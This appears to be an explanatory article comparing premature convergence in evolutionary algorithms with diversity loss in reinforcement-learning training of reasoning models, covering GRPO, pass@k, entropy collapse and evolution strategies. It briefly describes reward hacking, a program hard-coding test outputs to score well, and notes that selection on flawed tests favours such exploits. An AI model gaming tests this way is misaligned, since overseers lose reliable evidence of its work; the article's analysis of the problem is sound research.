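# Diversity in Evolutionary Search and What It Teaches About Exploration by Reasoning Models

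## Evolutionary search and reasoning models: the basics

Evolutionary computation is a family of search methods that imitate natural selection. A program holds a set of candidate solutions to a problem (the population), scores each one, makes altered copies of the better ones, and repeats. *Genetic Algorithms* (Mitchell, 1995) describes how engineers and scientists have applied the idea to circuit layout, factory scheduling and protein structure prediction. These methods share a weakness called premature convergence, in which the candidates become nearly identical before the search has found the better solutions.

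Reasoning models are language models trained to write out intermediate steps before an answer. Their training often stalls in a way that looks like premature convergence in evolutionary search, and researchers have begun to use that term for it. Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, describe training that plateaus early as the model concentrates its probability on fewer outputs. Whether the two problems share more than a name depends on how each kind of search works.

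### One generation of an evolutionary algorithm

In a genetic algorithm, the best-known evolutionary method, each candidate is usually a string of bits. In Mitchell's example, the string encodes a plan for a robot that has to get from an entrance to an exit. Each move (forward, backward, left or right) takes two bits, so a plan of 100 moves takes 200 bits. A plan's score, called its fitness, is higher the closer the plan brings the robot to the exit.

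In a smaller problem, the candidates are strings of six bits and fitness is the number of 1s. The best string is 111111, but the algorithm works only from the scores. It starts with four random strings.

| String | Fitness | Chance of becoming a parent at each draw |
|---|---|---|
| A: 110100 | 3 | 30% |
| B: 001010 | 2 | 20% |
| C: 011011 | 4 | 40% |
| D: 000100 | 1 | 10% |

Selection comes first. Strings are drawn with the probabilities in the table, which are proportional to fitness, and the same string can be drawn more than once. In this example, four draws give C, A, C and B, so D leaves no offspring. Crossover then exchanges parts of two parents. C and A swap their last three bits, which turns 011011 and 110100 into 011100 and 110011. Crossover happens only with a certain probability, and here the other pair, C and B, is copied unchanged. Mutation then flips each bit with a small probability.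 Here it flips the third bit of 110011, which gives 111011. The last step is replacement, in which the four offspring take the place of the four parents.

The new population is 011100, 111011, 011011 and 001010. Average fitness has risen from 2.5 to 3.5 and the best fitness from 4 to 5. Mitchell says a typical run lasts 50 to 500 generations or more.

But all four strings now have a 1 in the third position, so crossover cannot bring back a 0. That is harmless unless the best solution needs a 0 there, in which case only a lucky mutation can recover it.

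Every step has variants. Eiben and Schoenauer note in *Evolutionary Computing* that proportional selection can let one very fit candidate quickly take over the population, and that most practitioners prefer tournaments, which pick a few candidates at random and make the best of them a parent. In some algorithms parents compete with their offspring for survival, which guarantees that the best score never falls. Sudholt (2018), in *The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms*, analyses a version without crossover, in which one random parent produces one mutated child per step and the child replaces the worst member if it scores at least as well. In all these variants, selection raises quality but removes variety, while mutation and any crossover restore it.

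### Sampling an answer and scoring it

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) write a reasoning model's response to a question $x$ as a pair $(c, a)$. The model first samples a chain of thought $c$ given $x$, then a final answer $a$ given both. Since every token is a random draw, the same question yields different responses on different runs. A setting called temperature controls how much the responses vary. Low values favour the most likely tokens, and high values spread the draws more evenly. Researchers call the model's distribution over responses its policy, written $\pi$.

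The evaluator scores the responses, as a fitness function does in evolutionary search. It can be a program, another model or a person. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) tested Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, on 164 programming problems and ran each generated program against unit tests, 7.7 per problem on average. In mathematics, a program can compare the final answer with a known one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives such automatic checking as one reason reinforcement learning became central to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. Training on scores from these checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

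An evaluator measures only what its checks cover. If it checks only seven test inputs, a program that hard-codes the right outputs for them scores as well as a program that solves the problem. Getting a high score this way is called reward hacking.

### From rewards to advantages

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, is a mainstream method for this training. For each question the current model writes a group of $G$ answers, and the evaluator gives them rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. The advantage of answer $i$ is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group standard deviation:

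$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token in the answer receives this same advantage. The update then raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. To keep the steps small, clipping removes the gain from moving a token's probability too far from its old value in one update, and a penalty term grows as the policy drifts away from a reference model. The *DeepSeekMath* run used groups of 64 answers on about 144,000 mathematics questions.

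Suppose eight answers each receive a reward of 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. If two are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If seven are correct, each correct answer gets +0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65. If all eight receive the same reward, the standard deviation is zero and the group gives no signal.

When a share $p$ of the answers to a question is correct, the gap between right and wrong answers is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This gap is smallest at $p = 1/2$ and widens as the model approaches perfect accuracy on the question. Jia and colleagues instead give each question a fixed total reward, so the gap shrinks as more answers become correct. They report gains of up to 10 points on the AIME 2024 and 2025 competition problems. Each set has thirty problems, so 10 points equals three problems.

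The formula has no term for how an answer was reached, and this omission is what matters most for variety. Suppose six of the seven correct answers to a geometry question use coordinates and one uses a symmetry argument. All seven get +0.38, so the coordinate method is reinforced six times and the symmetry argument once.

### Pass@k

A common way to notice lost variety is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Simply drawing $k$ answers and looking gives a noisy estimate. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number $n$ for each problem (200 in their tests), count the correct ones, $c$, and compute

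$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ answers, picked at random from the $n$ without replacement, are all wrong. With ten answers, two of them correct, and $k = 5$, it is 56/252, so the estimate is 0.78. The formula above is unbiased, but Chen and colleagues show that the shortcut $1-(1-c/n)^k$, which gives 0.67 here, is biased.

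Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. For a model with 679 million parameters, the best temperature was 0.2 for one sample and 0.8 for a hundred, because higher temperatures give more varied answers and pass@$k$ counts a problem as solved if any of the $k$ answers is right.

Pass@1 and pass@k can move in opposite directions. For example, on a test of two questions, a model that solves each with probability 0.3 has a pass@1 of 30% and a pass@16 of 99.7%. A second model that always solves one question and never the other scores 50% on both measures. Training that turned the first model into the second would look like progress if only pass@1 were measured. *DeepSeekMath* reported a milder case, in which reinforcement learning improved the accuracy of a majority vote among the answers but left pass@k unchanged.

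However, pass@k does not measure how many strategies a model has, so a model with five ways of solving a problem can have the same pass@k as a model with one.

### Three places where a language model searches

"Search" can mean three things for a language model, and a remedy that suits one may make no sense for another. The model can search during training, by parallel sampling (answering one question many times), or in a rewriting loop (revising earlier programs or answers). The last two happen after training, so both are forms of test-time search.

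| Place | Population | Mutation | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The group of answers to one question, for a single update | Randomness in sampling | Advantages shift the policy's probabilities |
| Parallel sampling | The $k$ answers to one question | Randomness in sampling | A vote, a ranking or an evaluator picks an answer |
| Rewriting loop | A store of earlier programs or answers | The model writes a changed version of a stored item | Scores decide which versions stay in the store |

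The rewriting loop is evolution in the full sense because each candidate descends from particular parents. *QDEvo* (2026), a typical example, designs heuristics for optimisation problems. It keeps an archive of programs that no other program beats on both solution quality and running time. To mutate a program, it picks one from the archive at random, has a language model write a variant, scores the variant on both measures, and keeps only the programs that still meet the archive's standard. *FlowPIE* (2026) evolves research ideas instead of programs, using a language model to merge pairs of ideas and occasionally add material from an unrelated field.

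A language model is a much better mutation operator than random editing. In *Evolution through Large Models*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022) compared the two by planting up to five bugs in a short function. Random mutation never fixed all five at once in 100,000 attempts, but a model trained on programmers' code changes did. In their main experiment, such a model started from one mediocre hand-written program and produced hundreds of thousands of working designs for simulated walking robots.

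But a language model's training data biases its mutations toward some programs over others. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) raises the possibility that repeated rewriting drifts toward the forms a model favours, even without selection. Mutation would then reduce the variety it is supposed to restore.

Parallel sampling draws all its answers independently in a single generation, so no answer inherits from another and the samples can't converge over time. If they are near-copies, the cause is the model or the prompt. Selection can also waste whatever variety there is. Chen and colleagues found that a fine-tuned version of Codex produced at least one correct program for 77.5% of problems within a hundred samples, but solved only 44.5% when they chose the sample with the highest average log-probability per token.

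Training fits the evolutionary picture least well. The group of answers looks like a population, but the program discards it after the update, and no answer is the parent of another. Only one policy persists. A strategy survives as a share of that policy's probability, and if the share shrinks until sampling practically never produces the strategy, no reward can bring it back.

The population can also consist of whole models. Ba and colleagues use evolution strategies, which make many copies of a model with random noise added to the weights, score each copy, and move the original weights toward the copies that scored well. They compared this with GRPO at equal compute, using 32 noisy copies for evolution strategies and groups of eight answers for GRPO. After training on grade-school word problems, the GRPO models scored below the untrained model on both pass@16 and pass@32 in 15 of 18 comparisons.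 Evolution strategies raised the average of both measures, though GRPO gained more on pass@1. The models in these comparisons had only 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the largest models. The population also lasts for only one update before it is merged into a single set of weights.

Most methods for keeping variety predate the use of language models in evolutionary search. In 1975 De Jong, in *An Analysis of the Behavior of a Class of Genetic Adaptive Systems*, introduced crowding, in which a new candidate replaces one that resembles it. Fitness sharing, which makes similar candidates divide their fitness among themselves, goes back to John Holland, the inventor of genetic algorithms. Sareni and Krähenbühl (1998), in *Fitness Sharing and Niching Methods Revisited*, credit David Goldberg and Jon Richardson with the improved version from 1987. Lehman and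 Stanley (2008), in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, dropped the objective and rewarded behaviour unlike anything the search had produced before. Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced MAP-Elites, which keeps the best solution of each kind, in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015). Language models were first used as mutation operators in 2022, in the work on walking robots, which Lehman and Stanley co-wrote and which uses MAP-Elites as its outer loop. *The Time Value of Evolution* (2026) lists several successors that improve programs by repeated evaluation, including FunSearch and AlphaEvolve.

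### The question

Which of these methods work in training, which in parallel sampling, and which in a rewriting loop? A method works if, for the same amount of computation, the search finds better solutions, or more strategies that succeed, than it would without the method. Variety alone is not enough, because a high enough temperature produces any amount of it, and most of it is nonsense.

Selection on a score also raises a safety question. Suppose a flawed set of tests gives 100 points to a program that exploits the flaw and 90 to a program that does the intended task acceptably. The second program is a safe alternative, but selection on the score favors the exploit in all three places. A method that protects candidates for being different might keep the safe program, but it might just as well keep five different exploits. Even if the safe program survives in an archive, it is useful only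 if someone can later identify it with a check other than the score that ranked it second.

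## Why searches converge too early

Convergence is premature when the population has lost variety and the search can no longer reach a better candidate. Lost variety alone is not enough evidence, because if every string is 111111 and 111111 is the best string, the search is finished. In evolutionary algorithms, variety falls mainly because of selection and chance, and a remedy for one may do little about the other.

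### Takeover and drift

Selection pressure is the degree to which better candidates get more offspring. A common measure is takeover time, the number of generations it takes for copies of the best candidate to fill the population through selection without mutation or crossover.

Take a population of $N$ with a single best member, and let $s$ random members compete for each place in the next generation. An inferior candidate gets a place only if all $s$ contestants are inferior. If inferior candidates make up a share $q$ of this generation, they make up about $q^s$ of the next, and $(1-1/N)^{s^t}$ after $t$ generations. On average fewer than one of them is left after about

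$$t \approx \frac{\ln N + \ln \ln N}{\ln s}$$

generations. With $N = 100$ that is nine generations for tournaments of two and fewer than three for tournaments of ten. A typical run lasts 50 generations or more, so an early lucky find can fill the population long before the run is over. Mutation slows the process, but most mutants of the best candidate still resemble it.

Drift is the loss of variety through chance alone. Suppose a population of ten has seven candidates of one type and three of another, all equally fit, and each member of the next generation copies a random member of the current one. The shares stay the same on average, but the counts vary randomly between generations, and a type that reaches zero cannot return without mutation. A type with only one copy has a 35% chance of vanishing in the next generation. Eventually all ten candidates are the same type, and the chance that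 it is the initially rarer one equals its starting share, 30%.

Under drift, the probability that two random members differ is multiplied on average by $1 - 1/N$ each generation, where $N$ is the population size. A population of 100 therefore loses half its variety in about 69 generations, and a population of 1,000 in about 690. This tenfold increase in size slows drift tenfold but lengthens takeover only from nine generations to thirteen. Weaker selection delays takeover but does not change the rate of drift.

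The two causes can also combine. The algorithm Sudholt analyses picks parents at random, so its selection pressure is low. On a function with two equally good peaks, copies of the first optimum it finds still tend to displace the candidates climbing the other peak.

### Entropy during RLVR

The usual measure of variety in a language model's outputs is policy entropy, $H = -\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a)$, where $\pi(a)$ is the probability that the model gives output $a$. It is zero when the model always gives the same output and highest when all outputs are equally likely. In practice, researchers average it over tokens.

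In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tracked entropy in 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters while training them on mathematics and code. Without intervention, entropy fell sharply at the start and kept falling toward zero. On average, 73% of the drop in entropy and 76% of the performance gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. By step 800 both figures were above 93%, so the last two thirds of training improved performance very little.

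Their explanation starts from how the model computes probabilities. Each output has a logit $z_a$, a raw score, and its probability is proportional to $e^{z_a}$. One step of plain policy gradient, the family of methods to which GRPO belongs, changes the logit by

$$\Delta z_a = \eta\,\pi(a)\,A(a)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $A(a)$ the advantage. To a first approximation, entropy then changes by

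$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log \pi(a),\ \pi(a)A(a)\big)$$

When outputs that are already probable also have high probability-weighted advantages, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. A rare output with a high advantage pushes the covariance down and entropy up. Cui and colleagues checked this on the model Qwen2.5-7B. The covariance and the fall in entropy followed similar curves, and the covariance stayed positive throughout training. It was higher on easy prompts, where the model's most probable answers are usually right.

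### Two correct strategies

Suppose a model has three strategies for a question, A, B and C, and uses them with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. A and B give correct answers, and C gives wrong ones.

Fitness-proportional selection multiplies each strategy's share by its fitness divided by the average fitness, which is 0.8 here. A's share rises to 0.75, B's rises to 0.25, and C disappears. The ratio of A to B stays at 3, and after that only drift can change it.

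For policy gradient, take the advantage to be the reward minus the average reward, and the step size to be 1.

| Strategy | Reward | Advantage | Probability before | Logit change | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +0.2 | 0.600 | +0.12 | 0.641 |
| B | 1 | +0.2 | 0.200 | +0.04 | 0.197 |
| C | 0 | −0.8 | 0.200 | −0.16 | 0.162 |

The ratio of A to B rises to $3 \times e^{0.08}$, or about 3.25. B loses probability even though it is always right and its advantage is positive. Accuracy rises from 80% to 84%, so someone watching only the reward would see nothing wrong. Entropy falls by 0.051, close to the 0.047 that the covariance formula gives. GRPO also divides the advantages by the standard deviation, here 0.4, which makes the same step 2.5 times as large and raises the ratio to 3.66.

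A becomes more likely relative to B, even though both are correct, because the model already produces A three times as often. Each correct answer earns the same advantage, so A's logit rises three times as much in total. The ratio of their probabilities depends on the difference between their logits, so it would stay the same only if both logits rose equally. Under fitness-proportional selection, A also gets three times as many offspring as B, but this only keeps the ratio at three to one.

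This extra growth comes from the update rule, not the reward. Natural policy gradient, a variant that corrects for how strongly each logit affects the probabilities, drops the factor $\pi(a)$ from the logit change. The logits of A and B then both rise by 0.2, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at 3.

Sampling adds something like genetic drift. If A and B each started with a probability of 0.4, the average update would treat them alike. But a group of eight answers will often contain more of one than the other, and the update reinforces the more frequent one more strongly. As long as some answers are still wrong, updates amplify this chance lead, whereas in an evolving population it would be as likely to shrink as to grow. Rare strategies also miss many updates because they are not sampled. A strategy with a probability of 5% is absent from a group of eight 66% of the time. *Scaling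 Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, also notes that finite sampling can shrink the set of outputs that training encounters.

The example gives each strategy its own logit. In a real model, all strategies share the same weights, so raising A's probability may help or hurt B in ways the formula leaves out. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* that entropy also depends on the clipping limits, the number of updates per batch of answers and the diversity of the training data. Clipping limits the relative growth of a token's probability. With the usual limit of 20%, the incentive to raise that probability ends at 1.2% for a token that starts at 1%, and at 96% for one that starts at 80%. When Jin, Gao and colleagues raised the upper limit to 28%, entropy no longer collapsed.

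Results from Cui and colleagues suggest that the collapse limits performance. They fitted the curve $R = -a e^{H} + b$ to their runs, where $R$ is performance and $H$ is entropy, and concluded that reward rises as entropy falls and stops rising when entropy runs out. From the first 36 steps, they could predict performance over the next 200 to within about one percentage point. They also tried limiting updates on the tokens with the highest covariance. According to the *Recipe* page in the documentation of verl, an open-source training library, this beat GRPO by an average of 2.0% for a 7B model and 6.4% for a 32B model.

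The trade does not seem to be compulsory, however. Jin and colleagues added a bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its starting level. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and ended higher than without the bonus. So the curve looks like a description of one training recipe. (Whether entropy measures the kind of variety that matters is a separate problem.)

### What a lost strategy costs

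Losing B doesn't lower pass@k on questions that A also solves, but it does on questions that only B solves.

Suppose A alone solves nine problems out of ten and B alone solves the tenth. The model cannot distinguish the two kinds of problem, so it uses A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.2 on every attempt. Its pass@1 is $0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 56\%$. With 16 attempts, it almost always solves the nine and solves the tenth with probability $1 - 0.8^{16} = 0.97$, so its pass@16 is 99.7%.

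If training increases A to 0.95 and cuts B to 0.01, pass@1 rises to 86%. But the chance of solving the tenth problem in 16 attempts drops to $1 - 0.99^{16} = 0.15$, so pass@16 falls to 91.5%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared base models (models before reinforcement learning) with their RLVR-trained versions, using Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B. They sampled 128 to 1,024 answers per problem on six mathematics benchmarks. The trained models led at $k=1$, but the base models overtook them at values of $k$ in the tens or hundreds. On one benchmark, Minerva, the 32B base model was ahead by about 9 points at $k=128$. Results were similar for code and visual reasoning.

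Their most informative experiment follows one model, Qwen2.5-7B, through GRPO training on 2,000 competition-style problems, with 821 more held out for testing.

| GRPO steps | Training pass@1 | Training pass@256 | Held-out pass@1 | Held-out pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

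On the held-out problems, pass@1 rose 15 points over the first 150 steps, while pass@256 fell by less than one point. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 rose only three more points and pass@256 fell by more than four.

With hundreds of attempts, a model can guess the right answer despite bad reasoning. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest grade-school problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one sound derivation for 24 of 25 problems and the trained model for 23 of 25, so guessing doesn't explain the result.

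However, the fall is less universal than the paper's summary suggests. Yue and colleagues also compared six training algorithms at $k=256$. Three of them matched or slightly beat the base model on the held-out problems, and all six did on MATH500, an easier benchmark. GRPO's figures in that comparison come from step 150, before most of the fall shown in the table.

### Narrower or wider?

Yue and colleagues concluded that the abilities of RLVR-trained models remain bounded by those of their base models. This is a much stronger claim than that pass@256 falls, and it has attracted several objections.

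Pass@256 is a net figure. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) sorts problems by whether both models solve them, only the base model does, only the trained model does, or neither does. Average pass@k can fall even while the number of problems that only the trained model solves grows. Yue and colleagues list the solved problems for two benchmarks, so the gains and losses can be counted. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems and the trained model solved 19, with four lost and none gained. In a range of about fifty coding problems, training lost four and gained one. These counts support Yue and colleagues' argument, but they are small.

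Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that standard training spends most of its effort on problems where pass@256 cannot improve. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, called pass@$k$, is $1-(1-p)^k$. One success in eight attempts suggests that $p$ is around 1/8, and $1-(7/8)^{256}$ is indistinguishable from 1. Further training on that problem can only sharpen the policy. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs (passes through the training problems), the share of problems it solved in at least seven of eight attempts grew from 16% to 64%. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

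Chen, Zheng and colleagues then updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. Pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's, while training on problems with more successes produced progressively larger declines. This is the best evidence that the narrowing depends on which problems the model is trained on. Their method gives a wrong answer a reward of −1, which can move probability away from failed attempts even when none has succeeded. Under GRPO, a group of eight failures gives no signal, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes this point in explaining why standard RLVR stays within the base model's reach.

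*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. Training on hard problems can help a model solve problems it couldn't solve before, but makes it forget easy ones. This forgetting hides the gain in heavily trained domains, but pass@k can rise on unfamiliar tasks, where the model forgets little.

Longer training may also help. In their 2025 work on ProRL, Liu and colleagues argued that prolonged reinforcement learning lets a model solve some problems that the base model fails even with extensive sampling, as *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) recounts. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* adds that ProRL improved performance on some difficult coding and unfamiliar tasks, while performance on others plateaued. But longer training isn't enough by itself, since 450 steps did more damage than 150 in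 the experiment by Yue and colleagues, and 20 epochs did more than 5 in the one by Chen, Zheng and colleagues.

Part of the dispute is about words. In practice, "the base model cannot solve this" means that none of 256 samples was right. A model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts on average will fail that test 37% of the time, so some apparent discoveries are sampling luck. Suppose training raises the chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10. One side can call this a new ability because pass@256 rises from 3% to nearly 100%, while the other can say the base model already had the solution. The first description is more useful to anyone who can draw only a few hundred samples.

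On balance, standard RLVR often lowers large-$k$ coverage in open models of up to 32 billion parameters. However, reinforcement learning seems able to extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model, judging by results from training that concentrates on unsolved problems.

### Evolution strategies against GRPO

If the update rule causes searches to converge too early, a different rule with the same reward should reduce the problem. Evolution strategies, which learn only from the scores of noisy copies of the model, are one way to test this.

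In August 2026, Ba and colleagues published a comparison of GRPO and evolution strategies. They trained three models on grade-school word problems (the easy setting) and tested each on six tasks, for 18 cases in total. GRPO fell below the base model at both $k=16$ and $k=32$ in 15 cases, and evolution strategies did so in 5. Some of the gaps are only a tenth or two of a point, so the counts matter less than the averages below. The last row is for a fourth model, trained on harder mathematics and tested on four mathematics benchmarks.

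| Model | Base: pass@1 / pass@32 | GRPO: pass@1 / pass@32 | Evolution strategies: pass@1 / pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0 / 80.2 | 42.9 / 79.9 | 41.5 / 80.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.1 / 78.6 | 47.1 / 77.0 | 45.9 / 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.1 / 83.0 | 61.0 / 81.5 | 59.6 / 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (hard setting) | 47.7 / 77.4 | 52.9 / 78.0 | 49.9 / 78.9 |

GRPO narrowed coverage in the easy setting but not, on average, in the hard one. This fits the overtraining explanation, since a model soon solves easy problems reliably.

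In the same month, Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) reported similar results in *Beyond the Best Guess* for models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. On grade-school problems, evolution strategies typically matched reinforcement learning at $k=2$ and did better at higher $k$. The base model did not overtake evolution strategies at any $k$ up to 128. For the largest models, Hayes and colleagues used reinforcement-learning versions that other groups had trained and released, so that part of the comparison is less controlled.

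Both studies gave the two methods the same kind of right-or-wrong reward, so rewarding correct answers does not by itself cause the collapse. Hayes and colleagues attribute the difference to where each method searches. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of particular outputs that scored well, while evolution strategies search for a region of weights where the model still scores well after random changes to the weights. The researchers argue that such regions allow a broader set of solutions.

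A simpler possible explanation is that evolution strategies narrow the model less because they train it less. GRPO raised pass@1 more in every row of the table, and evolution strategies left Qwen2.5-7B's pass@1 slightly below where it began. A fair test would compare the two methods at equal pass@1, and a few individual tasks come close to that. On HotpotQA, a question-answering test, the Llama model trained with evolution strategies beat the GRPO version on both pass@1 (29.0 against 27.5) and pass@32 (48.9 against 43.0). This result is evidence against the simpler explanation but doesn't rule it out.

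Evolution strategies are not designed to protect variety. A niching method makes similar candidates compete with each other so that different ones can survive, but an evolution strategy merges noisy copies of a model without measuring whether they solve problems differently. Ba and colleagues prove that variety among the copies helps before they are merged. If two copies solve a problem with probabilities 0.1 and 0.5, taking one answer from each gives a 0.55 probability that at least one is correct, compared with 0.51 for two answers from a single model with the average probability, 0.3. But users get the merged model, which inherits this advantage only if it stays close enough to the better copies.

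### How far the analogy goes

RLVR has a counterpart to takeover and something like drift, and policy gradient worsens early convergence by favouring a common strategy over an equally good rare one. In other ways, a language model has advantages over an evolving population.

A type that dies out of a population is gone, but a model's softmax never gives any output a probability of exactly zero. If a strategy has a probability of 1 in 1,000, 693 samples give an even chance of seeing it at least once. Drawing that many samples is feasible for an important problem at test time, but not in training with groups of eight, where the strategy appears in fewer than 1% of groups.

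Some strategies that seem lost may only be hidden by the sampling settings. Yue and colleagues and Hayes and colleagues both used a temperature of 0.6 and top-p sampling at 0.95, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach 95% of the probability. Suppose a model starts down one path with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. At a temperature of 0.6 these become 0.975 and 0.025, and top-p sampling then discards the second path, so it won't appear no matter how many samples are drawn. This can explain only part of the loss. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

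A model uses the same weights for every question, so training on one question can erase a strategy that only another question needs. A population of separate strings has no close equivalent to this. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that trained models correctly answered only about 85% of the problems they could solve before. The usual safeguard, a penalty for straying from the base model, did not prevent this. Yue and colleagues found much lower pass@128 with a small penalty than without one. Li and colleagues blame the form of the penalty, which penalizes the model for giving answers the base model would not give but hardly penalizes it for losing answers the base model would give. Replaying correct answers from the initial model during training preserved coverage better.

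The biggest difference is that the base model is worth keeping. The first generation of a genetic algorithm is usually random, while Qwen2.5-7B could already solve 67% of its training problems within 256 attempts. In the ten-problem example, drawing eight answers from the base model and eight from the trained one gives a pass@16 of 98.5%, against 91.5% for the trained model alone. This requires storing both models and lowers the share of answers that are correct. But the base model can only restore strategies it already had. If training discovers a strategy at step 200 and loses it by step 400, recovering it requires a copy of the model or the solution saved in between.

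## What makes two solutions different

Any method that protects variety needs a rule for when two solutions count as different. Pass@k has no such rule, and entropy counts every change of wording as a difference. Researchers in evolutionary robotics, who evolve robots' bodies and controllers, faced this problem long before RLVR and dealt with it by separating three levels at which solutions can differ.

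### Genotype, phenotype and behaviour

The genotype is whatever the algorithm copies and mutates, such as a list of numbers. The phenotype is the robot those numbers specify, including its controller. The behaviour is what the robot does. *Behavioral diversity measures for Evolutionary Robotics* treats these as three separate spaces. Biologists often count behaviour as part of the phenotype, as *Evolvability signatures of generative encodings* (2014) points out.

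A population can be genetically varied and still do only one thing, since thousands of different neural networks will make a robot fall over immediately. Conversely, changing the sign of one connection can turn a robot that veers left into one that veers right. *Encouraging Behavioral Diversity in Evolutionary Robotics* argues for encouraging varied behaviour instead of varied genotypes. It traces premature convergence in the field partly to fitness functions that reward completing the task regardless of how the robot does it. RLVR also rewards a model for completing the task regardless of how it does so.

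When a language model writes a program, the text corresponds to the genotype, the parsed program corresponds to the phenotype, and what the program does when run corresponds to the behaviour. A mathematical solution doesn't run, so its strategy has to be used in place of behaviour.

### Five levels in a language model

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, use a competition problem to show what they mean by a strategy. The task is to count the towers of eight cubes that a child can build from 2 red, 3 blue and 4 green cubes, leaving one cube over. One solution puts the leftover cube on top, so that each tower matches exactly one arrangement of all nine cubes, and there are $9!/(2!\,3!\,4!) = 1260$ such arrangements. Another counts the towers separately for a leftover red, blue or green cube and adds the totals, $280 + 420 + 560 = 1260$.

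Whether these two solutions differ depends on the level.

| Level | Measure | Cost | A case it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Share of word pairs that two answers do not have in common | Almost none | Rewriting $y = mx + b$ as $mx - y + b = 0$ counts as a difference |
| Meaning | Distance between embeddings (lists of numbers that a model computes from each text) | One pass of an embedding model per answer | Two methods in similar notation can look closer than one method with different algebra |
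| Final answer | Equality | Almost none | Both cube solutions give 1260, so they count as one |
| Strategy | Labels from people or a language model, or a comparison of program structure | Expert hours, or a few dollars per model tested | Labellers can split one method into two, or merge two into one |
| Rewards on sub-tasks | Differences between two lists of scores | None beyond running the tests | Two different algorithms that pass every test count as identical |

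The last measure comes from *Vector Policy Optimization* (Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues, 2026), which also uses such score lists as a training target. The measure adds up the absolute differences between two answers' lists and averages this sum over all pairs of answers. If one program passes only the first two of four tests and another passes only the last two, they are 4 apart. In a similar approach from evolutionary robotics, *Guiding Neuroevolution with Structural Objectives* (2019) describes each evolved network by its responses to a fixed set of inputs, 540 numbers in all. Two networks that both succeed can still differ in these responses, but their pass-or-fail scores would be identical. The reward measure can therefore distinguish between partial solutions but not between fully correct ones.

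### Wording mistaken for strategy

In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the measures that take little compute against human judgment. Seventeen annotators compared 80 pairs of correct solutions to 20 mathematics problems, with two annotators per pair. Two solutions counted as different if they used different mathematical tools, set the problem up differently or took a different viewpoint, such as coordinates instead of classical geometry.

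Word-pair and embedding distances often did not match the annotators' judgments. One cause is that correct solutions to the same problem share a lot of text, such as restated conditions and common first steps. This overlap, 61% in the median problem, obscures the part that reflects the strategy. The other cause is paraphrase. When Lee and colleagues rewrote solutions with only local changes of wording or notation, pairs with the same strategy ended up farther apart than unedited pairs with different strategies.

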